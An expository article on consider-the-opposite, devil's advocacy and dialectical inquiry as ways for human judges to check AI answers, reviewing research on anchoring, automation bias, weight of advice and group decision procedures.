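# Consider-the-opposite and devil's advocacy in the human oversight of AI answers

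## How a judge is pulled toward an AI's answer

Consider-the-opposite and devil's advocacy are techniques that have someone consider the case against a conclusion before accepting it. Psychologists and management researchers originally developed them for decisions among people. They matter for AI because people now have to accept or reject many AI answers, and tend to lean toward them, even when they are wrong. The person or model that decides whether to accept an answer is the *judge*. A fixed procedure the judge uses to check an AI's output, with or without help from other AI systems, is an *oversight protocol*. Research on how a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger AI is called *scalable oversight*.

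One simple example illustrates most of the ideas. A non-expert judge gets yes-or-no questions about law or medicine, sees an AI's answer to each, and must accept or reject it. The judge knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, but not which answers are wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An OpenAI model from 2023 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They first answered alone, then questioned the model freely (half of them after reading its arguments for both options), and then answered again. They scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, but would have scored 75% by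 copying the model's direct answers.

The counts behind that 71% show both *overreliance*, accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance*, rejecting it when it is right. Each participant saw one question on which the model was wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, so they failed to correct 62.5% of the wrong answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model's replies in conversation had supported the right answer, so the participant only had to agree. On the questions where the model was right, the same totals imply that participants accepted about 82% of its answers and rejected the rest.

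### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

*Anchoring* is the pull of a value or answer already seen on later judgments. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. Even an irrelevant number draws later estimates toward it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a solution is correct because it comes from a machine, and to pay too little attention to what contradicts it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to give extra weight to evidence that fits a belief one already leans toward and to discount evidence that does not, whether or not a machine is involved.

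Suppose the AI says "yes" and the right answer is "no". An anchored judge starts from "yes" and does not move far enough away. A judge with automation bias fails to look anything up. A judge with confirmation bias reads three passages and is impressed by the one that supports "yes". These biases may need different remedies. Hiding the AI's answer for a while can only help against a bias that begins with seeing it, whereas a judge who is already convinced needs to see the contrary evidence in a form that is hard to dismiss.

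In practice the categories overlap, and few experiments can separate them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, treats anchoring on an AI's output as one aspect of automation bias.

### When following the AI is the right thing to do

Even so, it is reasonable to follow advice that is usually right. Suppose a judge is right 55% of the time alone, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the AI is right is 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.34, and the probability that only the judge is right is 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.14. The AI is therefore right in about 71% of their disagreements. The judge does better to accept the AI's answer unless they have found specific evidence against it.

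In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the phrase "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, but they accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy in many domains. Moving toward the AI's answer therefore doesn't prove that a judge is biased. Moving further than the AI's record warrants would prove it, as would moving just as far as they otherwise would when there are visible signs of error.

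Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to avoid the difficulty by using questions that their chosen model almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 29.6, while people with AI answered 10% correctly, with an average confidence of 75.9. When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, the AI group's score rose to 17%, about half that of people with the same incentive and no AI.

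These large effects show how much harm the pull toward an AI's answer does when the advice is bad. They are weaker evidence that the participants were unreasonable. Someone who has had good experiences with chatbots has reason to trust the next answer, and the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail.

### Measuring the pull

For numerical judgments there is a standard measure, the *weight of advice*:

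weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a judge moves from an initial estimate toward an adviser's. A judge who first says 40, hears 60 from an adviser and settles on 50 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it outright. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality respectively. They also explain that 0.5 can be the rational weight, because the average of two independent, honest estimates is usually more accurate than either one, as their errors partly cancel. By that standard, people ordinarily give one another's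 advice too little weight, although much of the literature warns about giving it too much.

The pathology experiment applied the measure to AI advice. Rosbach and her co-authors asked 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the same people estimated again with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. On average, participants gave the AI's prediction a weight of about 0.51.

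That number needs care because it comes from a variant of the formula that divides the size of the expert's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction, so a move away from the AI also counts as reliance. A regression on all 560 estimates, which keeps direction, put the weight on the AI at 0.44 and the weight on the expert's own first estimate at 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. The experts could partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still moved them. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

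Even the 0.44 may be somewhat high. No group did the second round without the AI, and an expert who ignored it would probably still give different estimates two weeks apart. Where the AI was near the truth, some of that ordinary variation would be toward its answer and be counted as influence.

The AI's advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it did slightly more harm than good to their judgments of whether a sample lay above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold that laboratories use for some genetic tests. Rosbach and colleagues found 38 cases, about 7% of the total, in which an expert abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's incorrect one, and 29 in which the AI's correct prediction led an expert to correct a wrong judgment.

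Researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward an AI's answer when the answer is yes or no, so they usually count agreements instead. Agreement with wrong answers is the most informative count. In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that they had secretly set to return either the right answer or a tempting wrong one at random. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 45.8% in a group with no chatbot. Among people who had the chatbot, it was 71.0% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

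Overall agreement with an AI doesn't show whether a judge can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A judge who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, without exercising any judgment. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue for this reason that reliance should be called appropriate only when people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

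### Three ways to challenge one answer

Suppose a buyer orally agrees to purchase a house, pays part of the price, moves in and rebuilds the kitchen, and then the seller backs out. Can the buyer enforce the deal? The AI answers that the buyer can't, because a contract for the sale of land must be in writing. Our non-expert judge has to accept or reject this answer.

*Consider-the-opposite* is an instruction to think of reasons why a given answer or belief may be wrong. The judge gets no new material, but might, for example, question whether it really makes no difference that the buyer has already paid and moved in. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed the technique in *Considering the opposite* to correct people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested it on how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions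 of someone's personality. When a judge has been exposed to an anchor, the hope is that thinking of reasons against it will bring to mind knowledge that the anchor had kept the judge from considering.

In *devil's advocacy*, a colleague or a second AI takes on the role of attacking the "no", without having to offer another answer. The advocate might say that the AI has stated a general rule and ignored everything the buyer did, and that courts sometimes make exceptions for people who have acted on a promise. According to a Macmillan textbook, the advocate need not hold these objections sincerely. This distinguishes the role from *authentic dissent*, which comes from a person who believes the opposite.

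*Dialectical inquiry* goes further by giving the judge a full counter-proposal that rests on opposite assumptions, and both proposals are then debated. The AI answered "no" on the assumption that the missing document settles the matter. The counter-proposal says the buyer can enforce the deal, on the assumption that conduct settles it. Payment, possession and improvements together show that a contract existed, and many American courts will enforce an oral sale of land on that basis. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, classify both techniques as cognitive conflict and contrast them with an approach in which a group simply gets an expert's recommendation. A judge who sees only one AI's answer is in much the same position as that group. Researchers on scalable oversight call it *open consultancy* when the AI argues for the answer it picked, and *debate*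 when two AI systems argue for opposing answers and reply to each other.

On these facts the AI's "no" looks doubtful, and any of the three techniques could help. If there had been only a handshake, without the payment, the move or the kitchen, the "no" would be sound. The judge following the instruction would still look for reasons against it, the advocate would still argue against it, and the author of the counter-proposal would still write one.

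### The break-even ratio

Gideon Nave, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Conversely, a technique for challenging AI answers should help when the AI is wrong without hurting when it is right. Few techniques will do this perfectly, so anyone evaluating one needs to decide how much harm to accept for a given amount of help.

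Let p be the AI's accuracy. Suppose a technique raises the judge's accuracy by g on questions where the AI is wrong and lowers it by l on questions where the AI is right. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total and right ones a share p, so the net change in overall accuracy is

(1 − p)g − pl

This is positive only if g/l is greater than p/(1 − p). That threshold is the *break-even ratio*.

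| AI accuracy | Break-even ratio | Gain on wrong answers that offsets a 2-point loss on right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 3 points |
| 75% | 3 | 6 points |
| 90% | 9 | 18 points |
| 95% | 19 | 38 points |
| 99% | 99 | 198 points, which is impossible |

A technique that raises a judge's accuracy by 12 points on wrong answers and lowers it by 3 points on right ones has a gain-to-loss ratio of 4. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the technique adds 0.75 points to the judge's overall accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it subtracts 2.25 points, even though its effects on right and wrong answers are unchanged.

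The rule also explains Recchia and colleagues' result. Compared with copying the model, their participants gained 37.5 points on its wrong answers and lost about 18 on its right ones, so the gain was about 2.1 times the loss. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the gain must be 3 times the loss just to match the model's accuracy, so the participants were less accurate overall than the model.

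People can also rely too little on an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two procedures on ten datasets that ranged from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. In the usual procedure, one person sees the AI's advice and decides. In the alternative, a person and an AI judge independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The tie-break procedure was 10.4 points more accurate where the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate where it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, and pooled across the datasets the tie-break procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate. The main problem among people who received advice was underreliance. When the AI contradicted them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. They resisted the AI more than Shaw and Nave's participants did, perhaps partly because many of the systems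 were narrow classifiers rather than fluent chatbots.

The formula assumes that both kinds of error do equal damage. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to p/(1 − p) divided by k, so at 95% accuracy and k = 10, a ratio of 1.9 is enough. The formula also assumes that g counts correct final answers. When there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but on an open question the judge may replace a wrong answer with another wrong answer.

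### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting less

A judge who starts to catch more of an AI's errors may have become better at recognising them, or may simply have become harder to convince. *Discrimination* is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as distinct from accepting fewer answers overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists devised for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as exactly this sort of task. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice: the hit rate is how often people follow correct advice, the false-alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice, and from these one computes

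d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A larger c means a general reluctance to accept, whatever the quality of the advice.

If d′ is applied loosely to all the answers in the running example, where judges accept 82% of right answers and 62.5% of wrong ones, it comes to about 0.6, which is poor. A stern warning might make these judges more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If their acceptance of wrong answers fell to 50% with d′ unchanged, their acceptance of right answers would fall to about 73%. They would catch an additional eighth of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy would drop from 71% to 67%. In an experiment where the AI was wrong half the time, as experimenters often arrange, the same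 shift would raise accuracy by a point or two and look like a modest success. If the judges in the running example had rejected those extra wrong answers while still accepting 82% of the right ones, their accuracy would have risen to 74%.

Sometimes people can improve their judgments just by changing how readily they accept an AI's answers, and that can mean accepting more of them. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate. Berger and colleagues calculate that people would have done better simply by accepting more of the AI's answers. On a set of book reviews, where people scored 88% and the AI 84%, people's willingness to accept its answers was already close to neutral. To improve much, they would have had to get far better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

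To tell right answers from wrong ones, a judge needs cues that distinguish them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring, which a poor interface or too little time may prevent. When an AI's answer is challenged, the cue has to be in the challenge itself. If the objections to the "no" sound as good in the handshake case as in the rebuilt kitchen case, the judge has learned nothing about which "no" to reject.

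## Asking the judge for reasons against the answer

Because consider-the-opposite gives the judge no new material, it can work only if the judge already knows of a reason against the answer but hasn't used it. Supporters of the technique have evidence that this is common. The technique takes only a few minutes, needs no second AI system, and has changed the judgments of experienced professionals as well as students. Above all, it has worked on biases that persisted despite warnings, rewards and appeals to fairness.

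### Contrary reasons and overconfidence

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked why people are too sure of their answers. They suspected that people who lean toward an answer gather the evidence for it and neglect the other evidence. In their first experiment, they gave 73 paid volunteers two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, the volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They answered ten questions this way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated each reason's strength.

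In the ordinary condition, the volunteers gave their answers an average probability of 72% and got 63% right, so they were overconfident by about 9 points. After listing reasons, they gave an average of 70% and got 67% right, which left them overconfident by about 3 points. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not.

In a second experiment, another 200 volunteers chose an answer, wrote down the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, and then stated their confidence. Writing a reason for the answer had almost no effect. Overconfidence was 9.8 points without it and 9.4 with it. Writing a reason against the answer significantly improved *calibration*, the match between the probabilities people state and how often they turn out to be right. Overconfidence also fell, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, but this was not significant by itself.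 Koriat and colleagues concluded that people think of supporting reasons without being asked, so only the contrary ones add anything.

Better calibration would help someone checking AI answers even if they judged no more of them correctly. A judge who is 95% sure that the buyer can't enforce the oral house sale will accept the AI's "no", but one who is 65% sure may look up the rule or ask a lawyer.

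But a judge can become better calibrated by lowering every stated probability by a few points, which does not improve discrimination. Some of the volunteers' data suggest that much of their improvement came from a general lowering like this. Their confidence in the chosen answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for it, but at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason they gave against it. Volunteers who wrote a strong objection were therefore about as confident as those who wrote a weak one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that people still decide how sure to be of a particular answer from the evidence for it.

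In the same experiment, listing reasons may have improved resolution, which measures how well people's stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Resolution rose from 0.009 to 0.018, meaning that confidence accounted for about 4% of the variation in correctness without the reasons and about 8% with them. The difference was not significant.

The volunteers who wrote one supporting and one contrary reason did not improve significantly, and neither did a further 44 who wrote both reasons before choosing an answer. When people had also written a supporting reason, their contrary reason often only qualified it. This may be a problem for the oversight of AI, because a judge who has just read an AI's argument already has a supporting reason, and so may resemble these volunteers more than the ones who wrote only an objection. But the volunteers were criticising their own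 answers, and people may find it easier to criticise a machine's.

### Why an appeal to fairness did less

Lord and colleagues compared consider-the-opposite with the more obvious remedy of telling people to be fair. In *How to overcome bias*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes their first experiment, in which they showed people with strong views for or against the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier, similar experiment, people's views had become more extreme whether the evidence supported or contradicted them.

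The researchers told one group to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence as a fair judge or juror would. This group was as biased as the people in the earlier experiment. They told another group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study just as high or low if it had "produced results on the other side of the issue". This group did not rate the studies they agreed with more highly, and their views did not become more extreme.

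The second experiment concerned impressions of personality. Someone who suspects that a new colleague is outgoing may ask about parties but never about quiet weekends, and so hear little that could prove the suspicion wrong. Again, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than an instruction to be fair did. Lord and colleagues also got people to consider the opposite without telling them to, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

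Stafford describes two explanations of confirmation bias that the death-penalty experiment can distinguish. If people are biased because they want a particular conclusion, appealing to their sense of fairness should help. But if the cause is that it doesn't occur to them to ask how else things might be, they need a method for doing so. The results support the second explanation. Someone who finds serious flaws in an unwelcome study probably feels impartial already, and can see the bias only by asking whether they would have minded the same flaws in a study they liked. A wish to please the experimenters doesn't easily explain the results either, because the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the experimenters hoped to see.

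The death-penalty instruction has an advantage over a request for objections because it doesn't presuppose that the conclusion is wrong. A judge could ask whether they would accept an equally brief appeal to a general rule if the AI had used one to argue that the buyer *can* enforce the sale. If the AI's argument is sound, the judge should still find it convincing after asking this.

### Selective accessibility

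The participants in the death-penalty experiment already had opinions when they arrived, whereas in anchoring someone else first gives the judge a value, which is closer to the situation of a person who reads an AI's answer first. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, cite a 1996 paper in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the direction of the bias reduced anchoring. In replications of well-known anchoring experiments, with 657 people in total, Röseler (2024) also found no evidence that forewarning helps.

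Mussweiler and colleagues explain anchoring by *selective accessibility*. Suppose someone asks you whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. To compare them, you test whether the average is 40,000 by searching your memory for knowledge that fits, and you recall that a Mercedes or a BMW costs even more. Expensive cars are then easier to bring to mind than cheap ones. You base your own estimate mostly on what comes to mind easily, so it ends up too close to 40,000. This can happen even if you know that the number is arbitrary, because it has affected which facts you think of.

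This would explain why warnings fail. People who know that an anchor has raised their estimate still have to guess by how much, and they are still thinking mainly of expensive cars. Listing reasons why the anchor is too high should remind them of cheap cars too, so that they base their next estimate on a more balanced set of facts.

### Sixty car experts

To test this outside the laboratory, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told them the car's age and mileage and let them inspect it. He told half of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the other half about 5,000 marks. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 marks if bought from one.

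The experimenter asked each expert whether his figure was too high or too low. Half of them then gave their own estimate immediately. He told the others that a friend had called the figure too high (or too low, if he had suggested 2,800), and asked what argued against it before they gave an estimate. These were the average estimates, in marks, with 15 experts behind each one:

| | Owner suggests 2,800 | Owner suggests 5,000 | Gap |
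|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the suggestion | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The owner's two suggestions were 2,200 marks apart. The experts' estimates differed by 47% of that amount when they were not asked for reasons, and by 16% when they were. Asking for reasons thus removed two thirds of the anchoring effect, even among professionals who had the car in front of them, which makes this one of the strongest single results in favour of consider-the-opposite.

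Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether the experts had been too polite to tell a customer that his car was worth less than he hoped until he invited them to. They argue against this because the request also raised the estimates of experts who had heard the low figure, and politeness would not have stopped those experts from giving a higher value in the first place. It is harder to rule out that the friend's opinion caused some of the shift, because only the experts whom the experimenter asked for reasons heard it, and it always pointed away from the anchor.

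A smaller anchoring effect doesn't always mean greater accuracy. If the right price was 3,300 marks, the reasons brought both average estimates closer to it. If it was 4,500, experts who had heard the high figure became less accurate with the reasons, going from an average of 937 marks too low to 1,370 marks too low. In that case, the high anchor had been offsetting their tendency to undervalue the car.

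### When the reasons agree with the anchor

The second study in the same paper was a small one, with 31 students. They estimated the probability that the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, would win the next election, and the probability that the opposition leader, Oskar Lafontaine, would become a candidate. Before each estimate, they said whether the probability was higher or lower than a supposedly random figure, either 20% or 80%. Some students then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. The results are in standard deviations above or below the average estimate:

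| Reasons listed | Anchor of 20% | Anchor of 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Why it would happen | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Why it wouldn't happen | −0.67 | −0.26 | 0.41 |

The anchors and the reasons both moved the estimates, but the reasons did not significantly change the size of the anchoring effect. Students who saw 80% and then listed reasons why the event would happen gave higher estimates than those who saw 80% and listed nothing.

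The theory has trouble explaining this result, because if the anchor of 80% had already brought the supporting reasons to mind, asking for them should have added little. Asking for supporting reasons did add little in Koriat and colleagues' study. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that people who have to list reasons retrieve more knowledge than the anchor had prompted them to. This reconciles the result with the theory, but it weakens the claim that consider-the-opposite works by correcting the specific bias an anchor causes. Listing reasons may just move an estimate in the direction the reasons support, which reduces anchoring only when the reasons oppose the anchor.

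Such a push can go too far. Students who argued against the 80% anchor ended up at −0.26 and those who argued against the 20% anchor at 0.12, so those who had seen the higher number gave the lower estimates. With about ten students in each group, this reversal could be due to chance, and an interaction between anchors and reasons can't be ruled out. But if the effects are additive, arguing against an answer doesn't help a judge discriminate between right and wrong answers, because it moves the judge equally far from both.

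### Two reasons from public managers

Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, tested a simple online version on a much larger sample of 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one scenario, participants set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email. In the other, they rated an employee's performance out of 100. Everyone saw a low or a high anchor, and some then had to give two reasons why it was too low or too high. The researchers asked for only two because people who struggle to find more may conclude that the anchor was right.

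| | Low anchor | High anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer, no reasons | 3.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Days to answer, two reasons | 5.2 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.7 | 81.6 | 9.8 |

The two reasons reduced the gap by 31% for the emails and by 47% for the ratings. All four shifts were statistically significant and ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 standard deviations. These reductions are smaller than the one among the car experts, but they are more reliable because each group had about 300 people. But neither question had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether participants' judgments became more accurate.

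The researchers' instruction also revealed which way the anchor was wrong, which they knew because they had chosen the anchors. Mussweiler and colleagues count it as an advantage of consider-the-opposite that the judge doesn't need to know the direction of the distortion, yet their experimenter told the car experts that a friend thought the figure too high or too low. Someone who gets an estimate from an AI usually has no such hint. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong in only one direction, so asking for reasons why "no" is wrong suggests that it is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the judge gets this request with every answer, the suggestion is misleading three times out of four.

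### Averaging two estimates from the same person

A judge who has to estimate a number can use *dialectical bootstrapping*, which Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*. The judge makes an estimate, considers why it might be wrong, makes a second estimate on that basis, and averages the two rather than choosing between them.

The arithmetic is forgiving. Let e be the error of the first estimate, counted as positive, and x the error of the second, which is negative if it falls on the other side of the truth. The error of the average is (e + x)/2, which is smaller in size than e whenever

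−3e < x < e

Suppose an event happened in 1800 and the first estimate is 1830. Averaging it with any second estimate between 1710 and 1830 gives a date closer to the truth. A second estimate of 1750 is further from the truth than the first, but the average is 1790, only ten years out. A second estimate can be almost three times as wrong as the first and still help, if it is wrong in the other direction.

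Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. About half were then told to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. The others simply made a second estimate. Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% in the first group and 0.3% in the second. Averaging with another student's estimate would have reduced it by 7.1%. Of the 50 students who considered why they might be wrong, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate. Their second estimates were not reliably better than their first, so the gain depended on averaging.

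White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed these data and disagreed. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain, which counts an unchanged date as a gain of zero. Students in the comparison group, who simply estimated again, gave the same date 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who considered why they might be wrong. For 29 of the 51 students in the comparison group, the median gain was exactly zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years to about 126, so the instruction added nothing. Both measures are defensible, so the experiment is only weak evidence that considering the opposite beats answering twice.

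A judge can't average a "yes" and a "no". The nearest equivalent is to become less confident and look for more information. This again raises the question of whether the judge also becomes less confident about the right answers.

### A chatbot that asks questions

A chatbot can also do the prompting. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to policy, reports a trial with 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. One task was to estimate how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900). Participants first said whether the number was above or below an anchor of 100 or 50,000, which the researchers described as random.

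Without a chatbot, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Among people who had to message a chatbot that was free to answer the question, the difference was only about 2,000. When using the same chatbot was optional, the difference was about 14,000 smaller than without a chatbot. For a fourth group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to withhold answers and ask open questions instead, including questions about the user's assumptions and about how things would look "from the opposite perspective". This reflective version reduced the difference by about 4,000, with a standard error of about 4,700, so it may have had no effect.

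The most likely explanation is that most people don't know how many babies are born each day and can't learn it by reflecting. Someone could roughly estimate the number by dividing the US population by a typical lifespan, but a general prompt to think again is unlikely to make them do that. A non-expert judging an AI's answer about contract law has the same problem.

The trial can't isolate the effect of consider-the-opposite, because the opposite perspective was only one of many questions the chatbot could ask. Also, 35% of the people with the reflective chatbot left before the end, compared with 6% of those with no chatbot. BIT warns that in the worst case this difference in dropout could greatly shrink or even reverse some of the results. The anchor came from the question rather than the chatbot, whose direct advice was useful, so the trial doesn't show how reflective questions would affect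 someone an AI had already misled.

### Fifty years of anchoring experiments

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, gathers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. Estimates average 0.825 standard deviations higher after a high anchor than after a low one (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If estimates follow a normal curve, the average person given a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people given a low one. The effect is smaller or absent in experiments with debiasing interventions, which can include methods other than consider-the-opposite.

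The meta-analysis also finds extensive *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. The anchoring effect remains large after corrections for this bias, and an earlier version of the work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small. The evidence on remedies is less reassuring, because researchers who tried a remedy without success may never have published the result. Experiments that included a remedy may also have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

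*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids much of this difficulty by using plans registered in advance and new data from 1,968 people. Debiasing again reduced anchoring, while rewards for accuracy made little or no difference. Together with the public managers' results, this is good evidence that following a suitable procedure can make people less anchored. The best guide to the effect of the consider-the-opposite instruction itself is still the range of 0.23 to 0.76 standard deviations among the public managers.

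The metastudy's results fit selective accessibility less well than they fit the older idea that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, or accounts based on noise in people's judgments. Consider-the-opposite could still work if one of these is right. If people stop adjusting too soon, for example, a reason why the anchor is wrong gives them a reason to continue. But then there is less reason to think that the technique restores a balanced view of the evidence, and the procedure gives people no way to tell when they have adjusted enough.

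### Correcting an error that isn't there

Most of these experiments favour consider-the-opposite. The researchers picked anchors that were too high or too low, or questions on which people tend to be overconfident, so moving away from the anchor or becoming less sure was usually an improvement. But a judge whose AI is right 75% of the time will mostly be looking for reasons against correct answers.

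Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge the danger in a note at the end of their paper, writing that considering the opposite "does not inevitably improve judgment". People who wrongly believe that something has biased them may correct for an influence that doesn't exist, and so distort an accurate judgment. In the handshake case, a judge who was right to accept the AI's "no" may think of two plausible objections and change their mind.

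## Appointing an opponent in group decisions

A judge who can't think of a good objection may still recognise one when someone else makes it. An appointed opponent can therefore help where consider-the-opposite can't. The opponent may know things the judge doesn't and has the job of looking for more. The judge also no longer has to argue against a conclusion they already favour.

Most of the evidence comes from managers and students making decisions in groups, which have problems of their own. *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006) describes how groups tend to discuss facts every member already knows and neglect facts only one member knows. When the shared facts favour the wrong option, they tend to decide badly. A member who disagrees with the majority may also keep quiet. If the procedure requires an objection, someone has to look for the neglected facts, and anyone who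 already has doubts gets an excuse to voice them.

### Four procedures on one business case

Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, gives the example of a company whose market share keeps falling. Suppose it makes water pumps, and a planner recommends merging its two divisions and closing a plant so that it can lower its prices. The plan assumes that customers are leaving because rivals are cheaper. Simko points out that reorganising to cut costs may be the wrong strategy if the real problem is a sales force that has lost its motivation.

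Under *expert advice*, the managers read the planner's recommendation and adopt, amend or reject it. Nobody has the job of questioning it.

In a *consensus* procedure, the managers discuss why sales are falling and keep talking until they find a plan everyone can accept. They are free to disagree, but no one has to, and a manager who doubts that price is the problem may drop the point to end the meeting.

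In devil's advocacy, the advocate attacks the planner's recommendation and the assumptions behind it. The advocate might want to know whether anyone has asked the lost customers why they left, whether some of them went to rivals that charge more, and whether the best remaining salespeople will resign when the divisions merge. The managers then repair the plan or write another one.

In dialectical inquiry, the opponents assume instead that customers are leaving because demoralised salespeople have neglected them, and they propose to keep both divisions and spend the money on pay and training. Both sides use the same data to defend their plans. If sales fell most in the north, where a rival cut its prices and half the sales staff resigned, both sides will cite the north as evidence. After the debate, the managers decide which assumptions they believe and base a third plan on them.

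Managers can participate in either kind of opposition actively, by arguing the two sides themselves, or passively, by reading a critique or counterplan that someone else has written. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and concluded that the type of participation affects the results.

### Mason's field study and the dispute that followed

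Richard Mason brought dialectical inquiry into strategic planning with a field study published in 1969. He drew on the philosopher C. West Churchman's interpretation of Hegel, in which the conflict between a thesis and its antithesis produces a synthesis. According to Simko, Mason found a company where two groups of top executives held "almost completely contrary views" about how to run it. They had to make a decision before they could test their assumptions.

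Mason presented both sides of the debate himself and concentrated on each side's assumptions. He went through ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that every item could support either plan. He allowed no new evidence. The executives disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret the data, though they had thought they disagreed about the data itself. They then drew up a new plan.

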